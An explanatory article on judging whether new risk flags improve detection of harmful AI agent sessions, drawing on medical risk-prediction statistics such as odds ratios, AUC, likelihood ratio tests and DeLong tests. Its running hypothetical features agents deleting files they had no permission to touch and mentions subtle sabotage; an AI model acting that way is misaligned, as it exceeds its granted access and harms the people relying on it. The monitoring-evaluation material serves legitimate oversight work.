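# Statistical significance and improved detection in risk flags for AI systems

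## What a risk flag is and how its performance is measured

A risk flag is a signal, or a score with a cut-off, that marks a case for review, restriction or blocking. Companies that run AI agents (language models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks) can flag individual sessions or whole deployments. A session is one run of an agent on one task, and a deployment is an AI system as a particular organisation uses it. Running a flag takes resources, mostly because someone has to review the cases it marks, so anyone who proposes a new flag needs to show that it improves on existing ones. People disagree about how to show this.

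The dispute is older than AI agents, and most of its methods come from medical risk prediction. Doctors use the Framingham score, for example, to predict a healthy person's ten-year risk of heart disease from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, blood lipids and diabetes. Researchers keep proposing additions to such scores. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) mentions C-reactive protein and fibrinogen as two candidates from a very long list. As with a new flag for AI agents, researchers have to decide whether each candidate is worth adding, given what the existing score already picks up.

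### One flag and 100,000 sessions

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, and investigators later establish that 1,000 were harmful, meaning they contained some harm of interest, such as an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. The other 99,000 were harmless. An engineer proposes a flag that fires whenever an agent opens a file of stored passwords. It fires on 25% of the harmful sessions and 10% of the harmless ones. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic or Prognostic Marker* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) works through the same pair of rates for a medical marker.

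| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag fires | 250 | 9,900 | 10,150 |
| Flag does not fire | 750 | 89,100 | 89,850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Two numbers describe the flag itself. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that it marks, here 250 of 1,000, or 25%. Other fields call this sensitivity, recall or the detection rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it marks, here 9,900 of 99,000, or 10%. Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is one minus the FPR. A perfect flag would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

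The odds ratio squeezes both rates into one number. It is the odds that the flag fires on a harmful case divided by the odds that it fires on a harmless one:

odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] × [(1 − FPR) / FPR]

On harmful sessions the odds are 250 to 750, or one third. On harmless sessions they are 9,900 to 89,100, or one ninth. The ratio is 3. Epidemiologists would take that seriously: Pepe and colleagues point out that unopposed oestrogen therapy, which doctors regard as a strong risk factor for cancer of the womb lining, has an odds ratio of about 3. (Many other pairs of TPR and FPR have the same odds ratio, so it cannot stand in for them.)

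Could the gap between 25% and 10% be luck? The usual check starts by pretending that the flag has nothing to do with harm. In that case it would fire at one common rate, and the best estimate of that rate is 10,150 out of 100,000, or 10.15%. Samples of this size would still show some difference between harmful and harmless sessions by chance, with a typical size (the standard error) of

√[0.1015 × 0.8985 × (1/1,000 + 1/99,000)] ≈ 0.0096

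The observed difference is 0.15, or about 15.6 standard errors. This multiple is the z statistic. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the flag and harm were unrelated. For a z of 15.6, it is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is under 0.05, or 1 in 20. Nobody could reasonably doubt that this flag has some association with harm.

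But the flag misses 750 of the 1,000 harmful sessions. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is also low, at 250 out of 10,150, or about 2.5%. Reviewers open about 40 harmless sessions for each harmful one they find. At ten minutes a session, the whole queue would take them nearly 1,700 hours. Most teams have an alarm budget, the highest false positive rate or number of false alarms that their reviewers can tolerate, and 9,900 false alarms would exceed many of these budgets.

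The flag performs well above chance. Reviewers who drew 10,150 sessions at random would expect to find about 100 harmful ones, while the 10,150 flagged sessions include 250. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the flag's performance, because the flag classifies 89,350 sessions (89%) correctly, while a rule that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99%.

### Why the p-value and the detection rate come apart

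A z statistic is large when the difference in rates is large compared with the standard error, and the standard error shrinks as data accumulate. If the rates stay at 25% and 10% and the harmful share at 1%, z is about 4.9 with 10,000 sessions and about 156 with 10 million. The flag and the quality of its alarms are the same in both cases. Pencina and colleagues note that with a large enough sample, even a medical marker with a weak relation to the outcome can reach significance. A company that logs millions of agent sessions has a sample that large, provided it can label enough harmful ones, and should expect to find dozens of significant signals.

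People regularly misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies of how researchers, teachers, students and professionals interpret such results, found that people commonly believe significance implies a large or meaningful effect. Even people with advanced statistical training made this mistake. Another frequent error is to read the p-value as the probability that there is no association. The p-value is calculated by assuming there is no association, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true.

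### The base rate

Precision depends on something outside the flag: the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = (TPR × b) / [TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

At the scenario's base rate of 1%, the flag's precision is 2.5%. If 10% of sessions were harmful, the same flag would have a precision of about 22%. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would fall to about 0.025%, or about 4,000 false alarms for each harmful session it caught.

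This matters when reading an evaluation because test sets rarely have the same base rate as real use. An evaluator might gather 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless sessions. The flag would then fire 250 times correctly and 100 times falsely, for a precision of 71%, which would be useless for predicting the precision reviewers will see. Pepe and colleagues note that this kind of sampling doesn't affect the TPR and FPR, because the TPR is calculated only from harmful cases and the FPR only from harmless ones. Estimating precision in real use requires either a sample with the natural mix of cases or an outside estimate of the base rate.

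Cook (2007) warns in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* that even the TPR and FPR shift with the mix of cases; a test usually catches more of the severe cases of a disease than of the mild ones. Similarly, a flag with a TPR of 25% on blatant file deletion might have a lower TPR on subtle sabotage.

### Scores, ranking and probabilities

Many flags begin as a score, which becomes a flag only when somebody chooses a cut-off. A common way to build one is logistic regression, a model in which the logarithm of the odds of harm is a weighted sum of the signals:

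log odds of harm = α + βX

Here X is the signal, β is its coefficient and α is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. Raising X by one unit multiplies the odds of harm by exp(β), which is called an odds ratio. If the password-file flag is the only signal, with X equal to 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, β is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The fitted model gives flagged sessions a 2.5% probability of harm and unflagged sessions 0.8%. The odds ratio for a continuous signal depends on its units, so odds ratios are awkward for comparing signals measured on different scales.

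When a flag is based on a score, an evaluator can vary the cut-off from strict to lax and record the TPR and FPR at each setting. The plot of TPR against FPR is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the score doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones, the curve is a diagonal line, because the flag fires at the same rate on both. A good score's curve bends towards the top left corner. To use the flag, a team has to choose one cut-off, which together with its TPR and FPR is called the operating point. The password-file flag has no cut-off to vary, so it gives a single point, at an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 25%.

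The area under the ROC curve (AUC, also AUROC or the C statistic) runs from 0.5 for a worthless score to 1 for a perfect one. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case has a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counted as half. For the password-file flag, the harmful session has the flag and the harmless one lacks it in 22.5% of pairs, the reverse is true in 7.5%, and the remaining 70% are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.225 + 0.35, or 0.575. Cook cautions that an AUC of 0.8 does not mean that the score classifies 80% of cases correctly, or that a case with a high score has an 80% chance of being harmful.

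AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates harmful from harmless cases. It depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 5% risk to each of 2,000 sessions and about 100 of them prove harmful, it is well calibrated for that group. In an example from Cook, a model gives every case a probability of 0.52 and every non-case 0.51. This model discriminates perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but in the 100,000 sessions it would predict about 51,000 harmful ones when there are 1,000. A reviewer could still use its scores to choose which sessions to open first, but not to judge whether a given session is risky enough to stop.

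Calibration also matters more when the outcome has not happened yet. Cook distinguishes diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or does not, from prognosis, where the outcome is still undetermined and a model can give at most a probability. For AI systems, flagging a finished session is closer to diagnosis, and rating a deployment before launch is closer to prognosis.

### Baseline and increment

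We have considered the password-file flag alone so far, but real flags are rarely used alone. The baseline is the model or monitor already in use, and the increment is the change in a performance measure when the new flag is added to it. Suppose the company's existing monitor flags 600 of the 1,000 harmful sessions. The new flag catches 250 harmful sessions, but the table above doesn't show how many of them the monitor also catches. The new flag could therefore add anywhere from 0 to 250 catches, and its odds ratio would be 3 in every case.

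Analysts usually approach this by putting both signals in one regression:

log odds of harm = α + β₁ × baseline score + β₂ × new signal

The hypothesis being tested is that β₂ is zero, meaning that the new signal adds no information about harm once the baseline score is known. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the signal has independent significance, and medical researchers call it an "independent" predictor or risk factor. The word misleads people, because an "independent" signal can still be related to the baseline's signals and may have no separate causal effect. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, stress that an adjusted coefficient is an association conditional on whichever other variables the analyst included.

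A new predictor can be statistically significant after adjustment for an existing one and still improve detection only slightly. Pepe and colleagues took a blood marker for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9, as the baseline and added another, CA-125. After adjustment for CA-19-9, the new marker had an odds ratio of 2.54 and a p-value of 0.002. At a false positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of cancers and the combination detected 71%, a gain that Pepe and colleagues judged minimal for classification. The same gain across 1,000 harmful AI sessions would mean detecting 30 more. Holding the false positive rate fixed makes the comparison fair, because any extra flag can raise the true positive rate if the extra false alarms aren't counted.

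### Three uses of a risk factor

Some of the disagreement over new signals arises because "risk factor" has several meanings. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found the term in 59 of them. In some it meant a known cause, and in others a target for action.

One job of a risk flag is to explain harm so that somebody can prevent it. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, show how much explaining harm can differ from predicting it. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers predict cancer, but cleaning them would not prevent it. HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease, and researchers spent decades trying to intervene on it, even developing a whole class of drugs that failed, before evidence accumulated that it was not a cause. A factor can also cause harm without helping to predict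 it, if it is present in every case. If every agent in the scenario can delete files, that permission helps explain the deletions but doesn't help identify the harmful sessions.

Reviewers can also use a risk flag to rank cases. If they have time for 500 sessions, they want the 500 most likely to be harmful. A signal can serve this purpose even if it is only a by-product of harm, as long as it ranks harmful sessions near the top.

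The remaining job of a flag is to trigger an action, which requires someone to decide how much risk justifies the action, in addition to a good ranking. The password-file flag raises a session's estimated risk from 0.8% to 2.5%. That is enough to trigger a review if the company reviews every session with a risk above 2%, but if it blocks only sessions above 20%, the flag alone never triggers a block, however statistically significant it is.

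### Four views on when a signal has earned its place

Cook (2018) compares the main families of measures in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* and concludes that no one method is ideal. Four views on the matter recur in the literature.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) defend the significance view in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*. On this view, the way to establish that a signal adds predictive information is a single test of its coefficient in a model that already contains the baseline.

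On the discrimination view, the signal must visibly improve the separation of harmful from harmless cases, with a better ROC curve and more detections at a tolerable false positive rate.

On the reclassification view, a signal is judged by whether it moves harmful cases into higher risk categories and harmless cases into lower ones. Pencina and colleagues devised the net reclassification improvement (NRI) and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) to measure this movement.

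On the decision view, the signal must improve decisions at the threshold where people act. Net benefit measures this by counting true positives and subtracting false positives weighted by their relative harm.

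## The case for one significance test

The argument for the significance view starts from the fact that a signal can be associated with harm and still add nothing to an existing monitor. Suppose the company's monitor flags 600 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that the password-file flag fires on 35.9% of the sessions the monitor flags and 8.6% of those it passes, and that within each group it fires equally often on harmful and harmless sessions. Over all 100,000 sessions, the flag would still fire on 25% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, so its odds ratio would still be 3 and its z statistic 15.6. But it would be worthless to a team that already has the monitor. Among the sessions the monitor passed, it would fire on about 35 of the 400 harmful ones and more than 8,100 harmless ones, and reviewers would expect to find as many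 harmful sessions by drawing the same total number at random from that group.

Statisticians call this conditional independence, which means that the new signal carries no further information about harm once the baseline's output is known. Vickers and colleagues base their case on this idea. A signal can improve predictions only if it is associated with the outcome given the baseline, and if it is, a model could use the information it adds. Testing whether a signal adds anything therefore means testing whether its coefficient, β₂ in the regression of the previous section, is zero. Statisticians have had good tests of that for decades. On this view, a further test of whether the AUC has risen only repeats the test of β₂.

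### The likelihood ratio test

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the outcomes that occurred. To calculate it, analysts could multiply together the predicted risk for every harmful session and one minus the predicted risk for every harmless session. The product of 100,000 such numbers is tiny, so they add the logarithms instead.

To run the test, an analyst fits the baseline model, choosing the coefficients that make the log-likelihood as large as possible, and records that maximum as L₀. The analyst then adds the new signal, fits the model again and records L₁. L₁ can't be lower than L₀, because the larger model could always set β₂ to zero and reproduce the smaller one. The test statistic is

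LR = 2 × (L₁ − L₀)

If the signal adds nothing and the sample is large, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added signal. For a single signal, LR exceeds 3.84 by chance in 5% of samples, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

If the company has no monitor yet, the baseline model gives every session the same 1% risk, and L₀ is 1,000 × ln 0.01 + 99,000 × ln 0.99, or about −5,600.2. Adding the password-file flag to the model gives flagged sessions a risk of 2.46% and the others 0.83%, so L₁ is about −5,509.1 and LR is about 182. If the company had the monitor described above, with the flag firing equally often on harmful and harmless sessions in each group, L₁ would equal L₀ and LR would be zero.

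The Wald test, a common alternative, divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error and treats the result as a z statistic. For the flag alone, this gives 1.10 / 0.074, or about 14.9. The two tests rarely lead to different conclusions in large samples.

### Why no association means no gain, and the reverse

Vickers and colleagues argued informally that testing the coefficient already tests performance. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) proved it in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*. Let r₀ be the true probability of harm given the baseline's signals, and r₁ the true probability given those signals and the new one. If the new signal has no association with harm given the baseline, r₁ equals r₀ for every session, so every measure of performance is the same for both.

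The harder part is to show that equal performance implies no association. The IDI, the growth in the gap between the mean predicted risk of harmful and of harmless cases, gives the shortest route. With b as the base rate, the algebra reduces to

IDI = average of (r₁ − r₀)² / [b × (1 − b)]

A square is never negative, so the average can be zero only if r₁ equals r₀ in practically every case.

For the AUC, the proof relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all rules that use the baseline and the new signal, flagging a session when r₁ exceeds a cut-off gives the highest TPR at any given FPR. Those rules include ones that ignore the new signal and use only r₀, so the ROC curve for r₁ is never below the curve for r₀. The two areas can therefore be equal only if the curves coincide everywhere. If they do, the distributions of risk are identical, so the IDI is zero and r₁ = r₀. Pepe and colleagues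 extend the equivalence to a version of the NRI that counts any change in predicted risk, and to net benefit when it is equal at every threshold.

A significant coefficient is thus evidence that the best possible use of the signal improves the ROC curve somewhere, though the improvement may be small. Used alone, the password-file flag has an IDI of 0.0024, where a perfect predictor would score 1.

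A new signal may also improve risk estimates without changing any decisions. Suppose a baseline rates half of all cases at 10% risk and half at 90%, and a new signal splits these into 8% and 12%, and 88% and 92%. The signal is informative, but no case crosses 50%, so a team that acts at 50% would make the same decisions as before. Pepe and colleagues include in their list of equivalent hypotheses one based on a measure that depends only on which cases lie above the average risk, which is 50% here. That measure doesn't change in this example although the risks do, so its equivalence needs a further condition. The result holds for measures that use the whole range of risk, such as the AUC and the IDI.

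### Two tests and two verdicts

Researchers often run both tests anyway and get conflicting results. Vickers and colleagues cite a study of heart disease in which interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, was a significant predictor after adjustment for the standard risk factors (p = 0.03). The AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.783, but the researchers reported the increase as non-significant. In a study of high-grade prostate cancer, body mass index had a p-value of 0.001 in the regression, but the AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.725 with a p-value of 0.6.

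The AUC test's null hypothesis is a difference of exactly zero, and by the equivalence above, a real link rules that out. These results therefore can't be taken to mean that the regression detected a real link and the AUC test found it too weak to matter. In each pair, either the regression result is a false positive or the AUC test missed a real effect, possibly because it had too little power.

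Vickers and colleagues ran a simulation to find out which. They generated samples of 500 cases with two normally distributed predictors, a baseline and a new one. Each predictor had a standard deviation of 1, and they set how much higher its mean was in cases with the outcome. They fitted logistic regressions with and without the new predictor, applied the likelihood ratio and Wald tests, and compared the two models' AUCs with the DeLong test, the standard test for two AUCs measured on the same cases. They repeated this 2,000 times for each setting.

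A test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of runs when the new predictor is pure noise. The likelihood ratio test rejected in 4.3% to 5.9% of runs, depending on the setting. The DeLong test rejected in at most 0.6%. The table gives the share of runs with a significant result when the two predictors were uncorrelated and the baseline effect was 0.3 standard deviations.

| Effect of the new predictor | Likelihood ratio test | DeLong test on the AUCs |
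|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise) | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.595 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 0.905 | 0.359 |

If a signal has a real effect of 0.2, an engineer who requires a significant AUC test would discard it nine times out of ten. The DeLong test also lost power as the baseline improved. For the same effect of 0.2, its power was 0.196 with a worthless baseline and 0.096 with a baseline effect of 0.3, while the power of the likelihood ratio test hardly changed.

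(The published table's caption gives the prevalence of the outcome as 20%, but the text and appendix give 50%. The figure of 50% must be right. A standard power calculation for an effect of 0.2 in 500 cases gives about 61% at that prevalence and 43% at a prevalence of 20%. Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, reran the simulation at 50% and got 0.60 for the Wald test and 0.11 for the DeLong test.)

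Pepe and colleagues found much the same with a rarer outcome (100 cases and 900 non-cases) and a better baseline (an AUC of 0.7). When they added a marker with an effect of 0.37, the Wald test detected it in 91% of runs and the DeLong test in 28%. They also tried an AUC test with a cut-off set from simulated noise, so that it gave false positives for exactly 5% of useless markers. Nobody could do this with real data, where the true null distribution is unknown. That test detected the marker in 80% of runs, so most of the DeLong test's shortfall came from how it tested the AUC, and a smaller part came from the AUC itself.

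### Where the DeLong test goes wrong

DeLong and colleagues designed their test in 1988 to compare two finished diagnostic tests, such as two blood assays on the same patients. It divides the difference in AUC by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) argue in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* that researchers misused it by comparing nested models on the same data they had used to fit them. Two models are nested when one contains everything in the other plus the new predictor.

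Seshan and colleagues attribute the problem to two causes. First, a regression estimates the sign of β₂ from the same data used to calculate the AUC. When one useless blood assay is compared with another, chance makes it look worse half the time. In a regression, however, if the noise happens to run against the outcome, the estimated β₂ is negative, so the AUC on those data usually goes up whichever way the noise runs. Second, every fitted score depends on the same estimated coefficients, so the scores of different cases are correlated, but the DeLong formula for the standard error assumes that cases are independent.

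In one simulation with a useless marker, the DeLong statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23. With so little spread, it almost never reached the 1.96 needed for significance. Doubling the sample size from 250 to 500 didn't correct this.

Michael's *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values under the Null* gives a general explanation of why the distribution has the wrong shape. When a logistic regression has the correct form, its true coefficients also maximise the AUC. Small errors in the coefficients barely change the AUC near its maximum, and with a useless signal, the difference between the two AUCs consists only of these second-order effects. The difference therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, whereas the DeLong test assumes it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Its distribution isn't normal even in very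 large samples.

Seshan and colleagues built a valid AUC test by repeatedly shuffling the part of the new marker that the baseline could not explain, to see how the statistic behaves when the marker adds nothing to the baseline. The test's power was close to the Wald test's, and usually a little lower, so they saw no reason to prefer it to a test that every statistics package already includes.

### The reply from frozen models

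Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, accept that the DeLong test fails in these simulations but attribute the failure to the simulations' design. Vickers and colleagues had retrained the models in every run and tested them on the same data used to train them, and the DeLong method allows neither. Chen and colleagues instead simulated the scores of two fixed models with equal performance on independent test cases. The DeLong test then found a significant difference in 4.4% to 5.4% of runs, about as often as it should.

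The recommended alternatives can give too many false positives in small samples. With 15 existing biomarkers, a useless sixteenth and 90 cases in total, the likelihood ratio test gave a false positive in 10% of runs and the Wald test in 8%. Both rates fell to about 5% with 960 cases. An exact test of the AUC, valid when all the markers are normally distributed, kept its false positive rate close to 5% throughout.

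Seshan and colleagues had already considered held-out test data and were not persuaded. Even if the new signal is useless, the training data will give it a small coefficient by chance. The larger model's score is then the baseline score plus noise, which makes it slightly worse on fresh cases. Testing whether the two AUCs are equal therefore doesn't test whether the signal is useless, since a useless signal makes them differ.

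Chen and colleagues make nearly the same point. They say the DeLong test on held-out data concerns the two models as trained, while the coefficient test concerns what a model with unlimited training data could achieve. Both hypotheses are legitimate. A company choosing between two finished monitors needs to know which works better, and it gains nothing from a signal that would have helped if it had trained on ten times as much data. The coefficient test is more useful to a researcher screening fifty candidate signals on a small sample, since a promising signal can look worthless in a badly trained model.

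Pepe and colleagues also warn that the coefficient test may be invalid if the baseline model has the wrong form. Suppose a monitor scores sessions from 0 to 100, and the log odds of harm climb steeply above 80 but hardly at all below. A regression that fits a straight line will underestimate the risk at the highest scores, and any new signal that tends to flag high-scoring sessions will look significant because it corrects that underestimate. The analyst could have got the same improvement by fitting a curve to the original scores. Pepe and colleagues therefore want analysts to check calibration first. The likelihood ratio test also needs a model with a likelihood and a coefficient to remove, and Chen and colleagues point out that many classifiers don't readily provide these.

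### Effect size and sample size

Even a valid p-value combines two things that a buyer of risk flags would want to keep apart. Let d be the standardised effect, meaning the difference between the signal's average in harmful and harmless sessions, in standard deviations. With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless sessions,

z ≈ d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

When harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones, 1/n₀ is negligible and z is roughly d × √n₁. For a given d, z then depends almost entirely on the number of harmful sessions, so logging another million harmless ones barely changes it.

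An evaluator might test a signal with an effect of 0.05 on 10,000 harmful sessions, which gives a z of 5 and a p-value below one in a million. A second signal might have an effect of 0.5, ten times as large, but be tested on only 10 harmful sessions. Its z is then 1.6 and its p-value about 0.11, which is not significant by the usual convention.

If both signals are normally distributed with equal spread, and a team sets each cut-off to give a false positive rate of 5%, the significant signal catches about 5.5% of harmful sessions, compared with 5% for flagging sessions at random at the same rate. The non-significant signal catches 12.6%, so a team that ranked candidate flags by p-value would put the worse one first.

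The small sample is still a problem. With 10 harmful sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the larger effect runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the evaluator can't rule out that the signal is useless or that it is excellent. The evaluator would need about 31 harmful sessions for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and over 3,000 for an effect of 0.05. Recorded harms from AI deployments are often so scarce that their number determines whether the test finds a significant effect.

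### False positives from cross-validation

The calculation above treats every case as independent. Evaluations of machine-learning models routinely break that assumption, which causes the opposite error, too many significant results.

In ten-fold cross-validation, an analyst splits the data into ten folds, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set. Comparing a model that uses a new signal with one that doesn't gives ten differences in performance, one per fold. Many researchers run a paired t-test on these differences as if they came from ten separate experiments. But any two of the training sets share most of their data, so the differences are correlated.

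Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed papers published from June 2020 to June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. They found 210 studies that compared models by cross-validation and described their test clearly enough to assess. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that ignores the dependence between folds. This error was no less common in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their code. The 210 were a well-documented minority of the 1,875 studies that compared models, 1,008 of which didn't clearly report any test or confidence interval.

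Zeng and colleagues measured the consequences in 420 scenarios by building pairs of models with equal expected performance. The usual tests showed a significant difference in about 19% of comparisons, nearly four times the nominal rate. Repeating the ten-fold procedure 30 times with new splits, which many guides recommend for stability, raised the rate to 77%.

If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.1, the t-test understates the standard error of their average by a factor of about 1.45 with ten differences, and by nearly 6 with 300. The resulting false positive rates are roughly 15% and 74%. This happens because the t-test treats each repetition as independent evidence, even though repetitions add no new cases.

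The DeLong test is also unreliable here. On one of the datasets, it gave false positives in 21% of comparisons after one round of cross-validation and 77% after thirty. Yet the same test is far too conservative when researchers use it to compare nested models on their training data. Its p-value therefore means very little unless readers know how the scores were produced.

Zeng and colleagues note that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false, since a large difference may still be significant under a valid test. They propose a new procedure that splits the data in half and cross-validates within each half, so that the two results share no cases. They also recommend an older corrected t-test when data are scarce. A single split into training and test data avoids the dependence altogether, but the results can vary a good deal with the split.

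### What the test leaves open

None of the main defenders of the single test thinks it settles whether to adopt a signal. Vickers and colleagues put the test first, followed by the size of the increase in AUC and then the effect on decisions. Demler and colleagues advise researchers to test the association and, if it is significant, to estimate the change in AUC with a confidence interval. Kerr goes further in her course notes, *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Risk Models* (2023). She writes that showing that a predictor is useful takes far stronger evidence than showing that it is statistically significant, and that measuring the improvement matters much more than testing for it.

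Some clinical researchers now work this way. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* uses the likelihood ratio test as its main test and reports the change in AUC only to describe the size of the improvement. None of the six blood indices reached significance. The paper still gives confidence intervals for the AUC changes, to show how large a gain could have been missed. It describes them as approximate because Demler and colleagues had not evaluated how they perform for signals that add nothing.

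Pepe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to test performance should set the smallest gain worth having and test whether the true gain exceeds it, rather than whether the gain is zero. A company might require a new flag to catch at least 30 more harmful sessions per 1,000 at the same false positive rate. More data would then make a trivial signal less likely to pass, whereas under the ordinary test enough data eventually makes it significant. However, somebody has to choose the minimum and the measure, and the ordinary test is popular partly because it lets people avoid that choice.

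Pepe and colleagues' own example shows that a measure can pass a significance test decisively while its practical benefit remains uncertain. They studied 284 patients who had been investigated for a narrowed kidney artery, 67 of whom had one. Adding a blood measure, serum creatinine, to a baseline of age, body mass index and an abnormal sound over the abdomen gave a p-value below 0.001 and raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. They set the cut-off so that 80% of the patients with a narrowed artery would go on to an invasive diagnostic procedure. Among patients without a narrowed artery, the share who would undergo the procedure needlessly fell from 44% to 31%. But the 95% confidence interval for that change ran from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the study could not establish that adding creatinine would reduce unnecessary procedures.

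## The case for judging discrimination

A team deciding whether to adopt a flag wants to know how many more harmful sessions it would catch and how many false alarms it would add. On the discrimination view, an evaluation should measure both directly, because a p-value or an odds ratio is a poor guide to them. An association can be strong enough to help explain harm but far too weak to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

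Epidemiologists have made this point for decades. Khoury, Newill and Chase (1985), in *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors*, derived the formulas that link a screening test's sensitivity and precision to the relative risk (the risk of people with the factor divided by the risk of people without it) and to how common the factor and the disease are. Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999), in *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?*, complained that researchers propose needless screening tests because few people recognise how strong an association has to be before screening is worthwhile. One of their examples was serum cholesterol. Ware (2006) discussed the same problem in *The limitations of risk factors as prognostic tools*, a commentary on cardiovascular biomarkers. Pepe and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument in their paper on odds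 ratios.

### How the odds ratio limits detection

Rearranging the definition of the odds ratio (OR) gives the TPR that a flag achieves at a given FPR:

TPR = (OR × FPR) / (1 − FPR + OR × FPR)

The password-file flag has an odds ratio of 3 and an FPR of 10%, so its TPR is 25%. If the alarm budget allowed an FPR of only 1%, a flag with the same odds ratio would catch 2.9% of harmful sessions. To catch 80% of them, it would have to fire on 57% of harmless sessions.

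The formula can also give the odds ratio needed for a chosen detection rate and FPR. A flag that catches 80% of harmful sessions has odds of 4 to 1 of firing on them. At an FPR of 10%, its odds of firing on a harmless session are 1 to 9, so the odds ratio has to be 4 × 9, or 36. At an FPR of 1%, it has to be 4 × 99, or 396. The table gives the odds ratio needed for other combinations.

| TPR wanted | FPR of 10% | FPR of 5% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% |
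|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 33 | 333 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| 80% | 36 | 76 | 396 | 3,996 |
| 95% | 171 | 361 | 1,881 | 18,981 |

The password-file flag's odds ratio of 3 only reaches the table's top left corner.

Even a very large odds ratio does not fully determine how well a flag performs. In an invented example from Pepe and colleagues, a disease marker has an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women. It catches 97% of cases in men, with a false positive rate of 6%, and 94% of cases in women, with a false positive rate of 3%. The marker is arguably better for screening women, because mass screening of healthy people is affordable only if false positives are very rare. Comparing the odds ratios for men and women would not reveal this difference.

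Continuous scores have the same problem. Pepe and colleagues calculated the odds ratio across two standard deviations of a normally distributed marker, roughly from a low value to a high one among people without the disease. With an odds ratio of 16 across that range, a cut-off with a false positive rate of 10% still misses over 40% of cases. Researchers also compare the top quarter of a marker's range with the bottom quarter. In one of the paper's examples, people in the top quarter have 4.1 times the odds of disease, but flagging that quarter would catch only 45% of cases and would also flag 25% of non-cases.

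A flag can also have a large odds ratio and detect almost nothing because it rarely fires. In *Why Cardiac Biomarkers Don't Help Predict Heart Disease*, Wilson describes a hypothetical marker measured in 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 die within ten years. Only 11 people have the marker, and 10 of them die. The odds ratio is 40 and the p-value is below 0.001, but the marker identifies only 0.5% of the deaths. The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, which here is 0.5024, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

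Pepe and colleagues accept that the odds ratio can help identify a group with three times the usual risk. Such a group may be a sensible place to concentrate prevention or run a trial, even if most cases occur outside it. But they object that researchers also use the odds ratio to judge how well a marker classifies individuals.

### What a signal adds to a baseline

How much a signal adds to an existing monitor depends on the signal, the strength of the monitor, and how the two are related. This can be calculated with a simple model in which the scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in both harmful and harmless sessions. The mean is 0 in harmless sessions and d in harmful ones, so d is the separation between the two groups.

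The difference between the scores of a random harmful session and a random harmless one is normal with mean d and variance 2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The TPR at a given FPR is Φ(d − z), where z is the cut-off that produces that FPR. For a monitor with an AUC of 0.85, d₁ is about 1.466. An FPR of 1% requires a cut-off of 2.326, at which the monitor catches 19.5% of harmful sessions.

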